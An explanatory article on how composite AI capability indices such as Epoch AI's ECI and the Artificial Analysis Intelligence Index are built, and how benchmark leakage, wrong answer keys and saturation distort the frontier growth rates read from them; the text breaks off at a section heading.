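# Dropping or down-weighting suspect benchmarks in composite AI capability indices

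## Composite capability indices and how growth is read from them

A composite AI capability index combines a model's scores on several tests into one number. Researchers and forecasters use such indices to compare models and to judge how fast AI is improving. If the best model scores 136 one autumn and 150 the next, people take the rate of AI progress to be 14 points a year. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of the tests. Some tests have leaked into training data, and some have errors in their answer keys. Index builders then have to decide whether to remove such a test, repair it, replace it or give it less weight, and their decision can change the rate of progress they report.

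### Why builders combine benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share a model gets right. For example, GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for an American mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems.

Any one benchmark can tell models apart only for a while. According to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K had almost no room left for improvement, while OTIS Mock AIME was still too hard to be informative. By August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, so only FrontierMath still had much room for improvement. Epoch AI puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years.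 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put it at years or even months. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

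Also, nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and two models with no benchmark in common cannot be compared directly. An index builder can cover a wider range of difficulty and a longer period by combining many benchmarks. There are two main ways to combine them.

### Weighted averages

In a weighted-average index the builder gives each benchmark b a weight w_b, makes the weights add up to 1, and computes for each model

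I = Σ w_b × s_b

where s_b is the model's score on benchmark b and the sum runs over all benchmarks in the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, builds its Intelligence Index this way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 gives four categories 25% each and spreads that over nine benchmarks.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
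|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
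| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Problems with a formula, number or program as the answer | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding made-up answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Open-answer reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

HLE-Diamond has a weight of 0.10, so a model that improves from 40% to 50% on it gains one index point, regardless of its other scores. Benchmarks on other scales need a conversion first. AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a gain of 200 Elo points counts as a tenth of the full score and adds 1.5 points to the index.

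The weights reflect the builder's view of what matters, and that view changes. In June 2026, GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight in the index, at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0.1 excludes it from the index, though Artificial Analysis still runs the test and reports the results separately. The difference between a June score and a current one therefore combines changes in the models with changes in how the index is calculated.

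A weighted average of benchmark scores also has a ceiling. Its yearly rise is the weighted sum of its components' yearly rises, so a benchmark on which every leading model already scores 97% adds almost nothing to measured growth, however much the models improve. A weighted average is therefore better suited to ranking current models than to measuring growth over several years.

### Latent scales

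A latent-scale index has no weights set by hand. The builder assumes that each model has an underlying capability, which nobody observes directly, and that each benchmark has an underlying difficulty, and then estimates all of these together from the whole table of scores. The approach borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main example here. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation at its centre:

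score(m,b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

Here score(m,b) is model m's expected score on benchmark b, C_m is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

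Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

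The last row follows from the equation. A score of 80% requires α_b[C_m − D_b] = ln 4 and a score of 20% requires −ln 4, so the capability range between them is 2 ln 4, or about 2.77, divided by the slope α_b. ARC-AGI separates models sharply within a narrow range and barely separates them outside it, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a range almost three times as wide.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which places OTIS Mock AIME far above GSM8K in difficulty. With enough such overlaps, a 2023 model tested only on easy benchmarks can be compared with a 2025 model tested only on hard ones. The equation can be fitted even when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the 6,802 possible pairs. To keep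 the estimates stable, they left out models with three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI now asks for at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Ho and colleagues used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each model and also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Barry (2026) argued in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this fit gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

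Benchmarks count unequally in the index even though their weights are not set by hand. Epoch AI describes the index as giving more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. Some of the weighting is accidental, though. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty and entering both would in effect count it twice.

The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model, which its authors concede is not true. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on GeoBench, which uses images. They still found that the single number predicted performance well on most benchmarks with plenty of scores. But because models specialise, removing a coding benchmark could lower one developer's models relative to another's for reasons unrelated to leaks or errors.

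The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI chose both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These fixed points are called anchors. A score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a gain of 10 points is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

### The frontier growth rate

The frontier growth rate is how fast the index rises per year among models that were the best at their release. To compute it, an analyst sorts the models by release date and keeps each one whose index value exceeds that of every earlier model. The analyst then fits a straight line to index value against date. With t_i for the release date of frontier model i in years, C_i for its index value, and bars for averages over the frontier models, the ordinary least-squares slope is

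r = Σ(t_i − t̄)(C_i − C̄) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

and r is the growth rate, in index points per year. Models far from the average date have the most leverage on it, so the first and last record-holders matter more than those in the middle.

The best-documented estimate from late 2025 is from Ho and colleagues, who found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their scale sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The two models that anchor the ECI are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units is roughly 13 ECI points. This conversion is loose because Epoch AI has since refitted the index on other data.

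The paper also relates capability to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Across models with both measurements, capability closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). By the fitted relation, a gain of 0.55 units over a year corresponds to time horizons about 7.6 times as long.

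Epoch AI's latest trend uses data from 1 September 2026 and separates reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from earlier ones. The reasoning frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line is based on 13 models, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6 and does not affect the line because Fable 5 had already scored higher. A straight line from the first model to the last would rise by nearly 15 points a year. With so few models, adding one to the frontier or removing one can visibly change the trend.

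The choice of line can also change the growth estimate. In an earlier analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI kept all model types together, found 17 record-holders since December 2021, and fitted two line segments that meet at a date chosen by the fit. The best fit put this date at April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so the data support a speed-up more firmly than they support any particular month for it. Ho and colleagues found a similar break when they applied the two-segment method to their own scale, with growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Their single figure of 0.55 units a year averages over a slower and a faster period.

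The most recent record is above the September trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to early November, is at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval reaching roughly 174. One model at the edge of the interval does not establish a new rate, but the figure of 14 points a year predates this score and may turn out to be low.

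A figure such as 14 points is hard to interpret on its own because the unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI therefore treats the absolute value of a slope as meaningless and only relative changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress. In a test of whether a suspect benchmark distorts the trend, the informative result is likewise the percentage by which the growth rate changes when the benchmark is removed and the scale is kept the same. The published interval around a growth rate is not enough to determine whether there is a distortion. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the capability estimates themselves depend on which benchmarks are included.

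### Untrue scores and uninformative scores

Three conditions commonly make a benchmark suspect, and they call for different treatment.

Leakage, also called contamination, means that test questions or answers have reached a model's training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, the model scored 100%. Those vulnerabilities were already public and might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Developers can also tune a model towards a benchmark's style of question without using the questions themselves. This can inflate a score too, but it is not leakage, and searching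 the training data for copied questions would not reveal it.

A label flaw is a fault in the marking: a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or an automatic test that rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones. These flaws can raise or lower a score. If 8 of 100 questions have wrong keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores 92%, and only a model that reproduces the errors can score higher. A lenient automatic test raises scores by accepting solutions that do not work.

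A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates the best models. Its questions and marking may still be sound. Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, an "exceptional" evaluation in the same September announcement that dropped it from the index as saturated. Such a benchmark can contribute little, as the logistic equation shows. With the slope and difficulty that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a model at ECI 140 should score about 24% and one at 149 about 68%. Models at 165 and 174 are just as far apart in capability, but their expected scores are 98.4% and 99.8%, a gap that ordinary noise could hide.

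Leakage and label flaws make a score misstate what the model can do on the tasks the benchmark is meant to cover. Saturation makes a score uninformative, even though it is still accurate. In practice, these problems can look alike. A benchmark series (the scores of successive models on one benchmark, in order of release) may level off at 92% because the remaining questions are very hard or because their answer keys are wrong, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

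## How leaked questions and wrong answer keys change a measured growth rate

Leaked questions usually make progress look faster than it is, and wrong answer keys usually make it look slower. The size of the error depends mostly on when the flaw appears and which models it affects.

### Constant and growing inflation

Suppose leakage adds b_i points to the score of model i, released at date t_i. The growth rate is a least-squares slope, and such slopes add up. For a fixed set of models,

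measured growth = true growth + Σ(t_i − t̄)(b_i − b̄) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

The last term is the slope of the inflation against release date. If every model gains the same 8 points, that term is zero, so the benchmark's scores are too high but their slope is correct. If the inflation rises steadily from 0 to 8 points over two years, it adds 4 points a year to the benchmark's measured growth. In an index that averages ten benchmarks with equal weight, one such benchmark adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points a year. An index that truly grows by 8 points a year would appear to grow by 8.4, or 5% too fast. If all ten benchmarks leaked in this way, the error would be 4 points a year.

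A leak can also start abruptly, for example when someone posts the answers online. If models come out at even intervals over two years and the inflation jumps from 0 to 8 points halfway through, the fitted slope rises by 6 points a year, more than in the gradual case, which can look like a burst of progress. The leak has no effect on a slope fitted only to models released after the jump.

It's tempting to assume that a fixed share of leaked questions produces constant inflation, but it doesn't. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share λ of the questions and solves the others at its true success rate p. Then

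measured score = λ + (1 − λ)p = p + λ(1 − p)

If a model answers every leaked question correctly, leakage inflates its score by λ(1 − p), where λ is the share of questions that leaked and p is the model's true accuracy. The inflation shrinks as the model improves, because a better model would have solved more of the leaked questions anyway. With λ at 20%, a true rise from 40% to 80% appears as a rise from 52% to 84%, so leakage makes the gain look like 32 percentage points instead of 40.

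Constant inflation in score points doesn't change the slope of a weighted average, but it can change the slope of a latent scale. Latent-scale indices use the logit of a score, ln[s/(1 − s)], which is the inverse of the logistic function. Five extra points add 0.20 logits at a score of 50% and 0.75 at 90%. A true rise from 50% to 90% is a gain of 2.20 logits, but with five points of constant inflation it appears as a rise from 55% to 95%, a gain of 2.74. An index based on this benchmark alone would therefore overstate progress by 25%.

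### The ceiling that label flaws create

If correct answers are marked wrong on a share e of the items, a model with true success rate p scores (1 − e)p, and a perfect model scores 1 − e. With 10% of items broken, a true rise from 80% to 95% appears as a rise from 72% to 85.5%. In a weighted average of raw scores, the measured gain is a tenth too small, 13.5 points instead of 15. On the logit scale, the gain falls from 1.56 to 0.83, so progress looks about half as large.

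The logit loss is concentrated near the top. For a small improvement, the share of true logit progress that remains visible is (1 − p) / [1 − (1 − e)p]. With e at 10%, this gives:

| True score | Measured score | Visible share of further progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 91% |
| 80% | 72% | 71% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9% |

Wrong answer keys have little effect on a measured growth rate while models are weak. As models approach the benchmark's ceiling, measured progress slows even if capability keeps rising at a steady rate.

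Some error rates are much higher than 10%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists error rates for the original version of FrontierMath of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest set. If correct answers were marked wrong on all of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, a true rise from 60% to 90% would appear as a rise from 34% to 51%, and the measured gain in logits would be 39% of the true gain. Epoch AI therefore rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the error rate. A score of 51.3% becomes 90% if the error rate is 43%, but 83% if it is 38%.

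Wrongly rejecting correct answers tends to lower the strongest models' scores the most, because those models solve more of the affected problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, each worth about 2 percentage points in a set of 48. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, and regrading past answers gave credit only to GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models were not rerun, so they could not gain from this correction, though few of them would probably have solved the problem.

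Image classification offers a larger sample. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult to classify. When the study accepted corrected labels alongside the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its original errors were on images whose original labels included no correct answer. This scoring is generous because a model still gets credit for matching a wrong label. In a comparison that withdrew this credit, the best model gained only 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the gain included zero. The corrections turned 26% of its errors into correct answers but also turned 13% of its correct answers into errors, because some of those answers had matched wrong labels.

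### When models have learned the wrong answers

A model that has memorised a wrong key can pass an item that an honest solution fails. If q is the share of broken items on which a model gives the accepted answer, then

measured score = (1 − e)p + eq

A rise in q, the share of broken items a model passes, looks like progress. Suppose again that 10% of items are broken and that true ability rises from 80% to 95%. If the early model passes none of the broken items and the later one passes 95% of them, the measured score rises from 72% to 95%. That is a logit gain of 2.00, which is 28% more than the true gain of 1.56. Without memorisation, the same broken items made the gain look about half its true size. A benchmark's error rate therefore doesn't determine the direction of the bias.

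A score higher than a model could get by always answering correctly is a strong sign that the model is reproducing errors in the answer key. RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories, has wrong labels on about 10.5% of them. A model that always chose the right category would score about 89.5%, yet one published result is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) concludes that a model with this score must reproduce most of the wrong labels in the test set. It could do so without having seen the test answers, because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, and an identification code on most documents is associated with the label.

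Language models show a similar pattern. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions to look for wrong labels. One reward model, which rates other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels they detected 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. On a benchmark with 10% wrong labels, that difference would add 4 points to its score. They say that either leakage or tuning towards the benchmark could explain the difference, and that the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests reject correct fixes and that models are more likely to pass vague tasks if they saw them in training.

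### What a latent-scale fit absorbs

In a latent-scale fit, a distortion that follows a regular pattern across models can change the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope while leaving the estimated capabilities almost unchanged.

The simplest example is a leak that adds the same number of logits to every model's score on one benchmark. The fit makes the benchmark easier by that amount. Growing inflation can disappear as well. Suppose leakage adds k(C_m − C_0) logits to the score of a model with capability C_m, so that more capable models gain more. The expected logit is then

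α_b(C_m − D_b) + k(C_m − C_0) = (α_b + k)(C_m − D′)

for some new difficulty D′. This has exactly the form of the original equation, so the fit can treat the benchmark as a steeper one. If other, clean benchmarks hold the capabilities in place, growth in the index barely changes, whereas a weighted average would pass on the full 0.4 points a year from the earlier example. One drawback is that a steeper slope gives the benchmark more influence over capability estimates, so any irregular leakage on it then does more harm.

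Ceilings fit the logistic curve less well. Land and Bikel point out that when strong models systematically miss an answer, a fit without a ceiling has to account for the pattern by changing the slope or difficulty. Their point is about single questions, but it also applies to whole benchmarks. A lower slope can explain part of the flattening near the top, but the curve must still approach 100%, so the best models score below its predictions and the fit lowers their estimated capabilities. The effect is largest at the recent end of the trend. Epoch AI's equation has no ceiling parameter, so it depends on the rescaling described above, which can't correct for undetected label errors.

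Inflation that affects only some models changes their estimated capability more directly. A small score error δ on one of N benchmarks moves a model's estimate by roughly δ / (Ng), if the benchmarks are equally noisy and their curves all have steepness g at the model's capability. With the slope of 0.08 that Epoch AI gives for WeirdML and scores near 50%, g is 0.02 per ECI point. Inflation of eight percentage points on one of ten benchmarks then adds about 0.4 ECI points. If that inflation built up over two years, it would raise a trend of 14 ECI points a year by 0.2. For a model with only four scores, the minimum Epoch AI accepts, the same inflation adds a full ECI point. New models, which are at the end of the growth line, often have few scores at first.

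The error also grows as a benchmark nears saturation. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range. With the same WeirdML slope, a two-point error at a score of 50% shifts the estimate by about 1 ECI point. Between 95% and 97%, it shifts the estimate by 6.6 points if that benchmark is the only one used. Other benchmarks dilute this effect, and Epoch AI's current fit treats scattered inflation partly as noise, which reduces the benchmark's influence.

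If most benchmarks leak together, there is too little clean data to keep the capability estimates from shifting. The anchors then matter, because the ECI keeps a 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 whatever their underlying scores are. If leakage overstated the raw gap between them by 10%, each ECI point would represent more raw progress, and every clean gap elsewhere would shrink by about 9%. Leakage that helped GPT-5 could therefore make later growth look slower. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index overestimates some models when developers optimise for certain benchmarks.

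### Leakage that differs between developers

Every model is graded against the same answer key, so models share the errors in it. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of programs, found that treating label errors as independent between models overstates the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the labels changed rankings less than scores. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.90, where 1 means no change.

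Leakage depends on each developer's training data, so it can be much more uneven. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question and checked whether it reproduced other test questions with their answers. They then recomputed its scores on 20 benchmark entries, marking every reproduced question wrong.

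| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. These losses can overstate how much the leaks inflated scores, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, drops from 100% to under 4%, which is surely too low. But the test also misses leaked questions that a model absorbed but can't reproduce word for word.

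Uneven leakage can also change which models count as the frontier. Suppose four models are released half a year apart with true index values of 50, 54, 58 and 62, a growth rate of 8 points a year. If leakage adds 6 points to just one of the first three, that model outscores the next one released, which then no longer counts as a frontier model.

| Inflated model | Models on the measured frontier | Measured growth per year |
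|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 8.0 |
| First | First, third, fourth | 3.7 |
| Second | First, second, fourth | 7.1 |
| Third | First, second, third | 14.0 |
| Fourth | All four | 11.6 |

Inflating the third model's score distorts the growth rate most, because the fourth model, whose score is not inflated, no longer sets a record and is left out of the trend line. Six points is a large error for a whole index. If one benchmark in ten were wrong, it would have to be off by 60 points to cause an error that large, although smaller errors on each benchmark would be enough if a developer's training data contained many test sets.

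A trend fitted to record-holders is more likely to include such errors, because a model is more likely to take the lead when luck or leakage has raised its score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated the effect of luck on 14 benchmarks and found that the leader's score was more than one percentage point too high on seven of them. On Tau2 Airline, which has only 50 tasks, the excess was about 3 points. A constant excess would not change the growth rate. But if more models compete for the record each year, the luckiest model's excess will tend to grow, which will slightly raise the measured growth rate.

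It is less clear how often leakage changes how models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that it rarely does, though ERNIE's fall is a counterexample. The two findings are compatible if most developers have similar amounts of leakage and a few have far more. Those few may be enough to change a measured growth rate, since the frontier line can be based on only a dozen models.

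### Does inflation grow with model date?

There is reason to expect leakage to grow over time, because newer training data has had more time to pick up published test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large text collections for benchmark questions. It found none from AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, in two older collections, but found 10% of them in a web crawl from January 2025. For GPQA, the share rose from zero to 0.89%. On most benchmarks, however, the 2025 crawl contained fewer test questions than one of the older collections.

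Larger models may also benefit more from the same leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a finding by Kocyigit and colleagues that leakage inflated an 8-billion-parameter model's scores about 2.5 times as much as a 1-billion-parameter model's. Both models are very small by current standards, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to larger ones.

Recent evidence from one developer points the same way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared how often Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, stated hidden test rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that were not in their instructions. While solving tasks, the newer model did so on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 and 6 of 66. An automated judge produced these counts, and nobody has converted them into score points. Terminal-Bench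 4.0 makes up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index, so each 10 points of extra inflation on the benchmark would add one point to a model's index score.

The main evidence against growing inflation comes from *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model could complete rare snippets from a code repository, as a sign that it had trained on that repository. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the fix for each SWE-bench Verified task was still in the repository when the model's training data ended. Without the tasks that failed both checks, success rates fell by a relative 42.5% for 2023 models and 5.2% for 2025 models. They conclude that newer models generalise better and that the benchmark can still reflect real trends. The result also fits the earlier formula, in which inflation shrinks as models learn to solve the leaked questions anyway.

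Relative drops can mislead because a growth rate depends on changes in points. The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, a loss of 4.1 points. A 2023 model that solved 10% of the tasks would lose 4.3 points from a 42.5% relative drop. The relative drops are therefore compatible with scores being inflated by a roughly constant number of points, which would leave the slope of a weighted average unchanged.

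The comparison is also skewed because the remaining tasks were harder on average, with 14% rated at one to four hours of work, against 8% in the full benchmark. Weighting the difficulty levels as in the full benchmark raises the leading submission's clean score to 77.6% and shrinks its loss to 1.2 points. This method therefore detects only a small inflation for 2025 models, though it could miss leaked tasks whose fixes later disappeared from the repository.

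Better estimates will be hard to get, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed to leaks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reports an attempt to compare "clean" models, whose training data predated a benchmark, with "exposed" models, whose data did not. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model. With 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged it. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark from the middle of the period, which had clean and exposed models of similar ability. The effect there was 0.248 logits, or about 6 percentage points for a model scoring 50%.

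Ho and colleagues give the nearest estimate for a composite index as a whole. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they fitted capabilities separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks that they don't. Models scored an average of 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that chance could explain. Because this is an average over models, it measures the level of inflation, not its growth. The 0.12 units would account for about a fifth of a year's measured progress of 0.55 units if they had all built up within that year, but for none of it if they had been there from the start.

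## Judging whether a benchmark is too compromised to count

The 0.12 units that Ho and colleagues measured is an average across many benchmarks, but an index builder has to judge each benchmark separately. The builder needs to know whether models have seen the questions, how much that raises their scores, and how often the marking is wrong. Each of the usual tests covers only part of this, and each can indicate a problem that isn't there.

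### Newly written questions

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and check whether models do worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set called GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a quality review and a selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

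A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K suggests leakage only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this in several ways. They asked people to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group that also had four GSM8K problems. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two old models whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

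The models with the largest drops scored up to 8% lower on the new questions. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, but frontier models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for only its largest model. They think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, leakage in GSM8K distorted comparisons between smaller models much more than it distorted the frontier growth rate.

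Small gaps can arise by chance. With about 1,200 questions in each set, a model that scores 80% can show a 3-point gap without any leakage, so a pattern across a whole family of models is better evidence than one model's drop. Differences in difficulty are a more serious source of false alarms. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reported that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best score on its newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was 23.3%. Scale Labs attributes this gap to harder tasks, and it is not evidence that the Verified scores are inflated.

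### Recall of test answers

A score gap alone doesn't show whether a model has seen the test. To check, researchers can give the model part of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. If they have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can also measure how likely it is to generate the exact text of the test. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM8K and found that models more likely to generate its questions also tended to have larger gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so recall accounts for only about a third of the variation in the gaps. The rest could be noise or the result of training on similar questions.

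A long, exact quotation is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a short one may not be. If there is only one natural way to write a two-line bug fix, a competent model will write it without having seen it before. The researcher's prompts can also give the answer away.

Recall tests are good at showing that a model has seen a benchmark, but they don't reliably measure how many points this added to its score, for the same reasons that ERNIE's losses were hard to interpret.

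### Questions from before and after a training cutoff

A model can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when its training data ended. If a benchmark's questions have dates, a researcher can compare the model's scores on questions from before and after that cutoff. A lower score on the later questions suggests that earlier ones leaked into the training data.

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff is easy, but the later questions may be harder or easier. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, mention a model that did better on issues from after its cutoff in the related benchmark SWE-bench Multimodal, which leakage can't explain. They suggest that the later issues may have been easier, but they consider the sample too small to support a conclusion. If the later issues had been harder,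 the same comparison would have looked like evidence of leakage. In the BenchChecker study of SWE-bench Verified, adjusting for difficulty removed most of the leading submission's apparent inflation.

The comparison is often impossible for older benchmarks because they have no questions from after the model's training cutoff. Half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and the dataset behind it dates from October 2023. Current models are trained on data from well after that. Cutoff dates can also be misleading, because a developer may use newer material in the last stages of training than in the first.

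### Re-marking the answer key

Finding label flaws takes subject knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had fourteen experts review 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. Where they could, they looked up the question's original source.

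Experts reviewed a random sample of questions from every MMLU subject, 5,700 in total, and found errors in more than 9% of them. Because the sample covered every subject, the researchers could adjust for differences in subject size and estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Error rates varied widely by subject, reaching 57% in Virology and more than 20% in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry.

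Experts can also flag sound questions. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure annotators' agreement on whether a question had an error, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.0 in Formal Logic but only 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality. Some flagged questions may also be answerable in practice. For example, many Professional Law questions assume American law without saying so, but a model can still give the expected answer by applying American law.

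In Professional Law and Formal Logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. That is plausible where the answer key is clearly wrong, but in Professional Law some of the effect could come from questions that are merely incomplete.

Their rankings also show how a comparison can go wrong. On Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first when only sound questions counted. On Human Sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause this drop only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, but Human Sexuality isn't on the researchers' list of subjects with more than 10% errors. The original scores appear to come from a separate leaderboard, HELM, so the drop more likely came from a difference in how the two tests parsed the models' answers.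 To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, a builder should rescore the same answers.

### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

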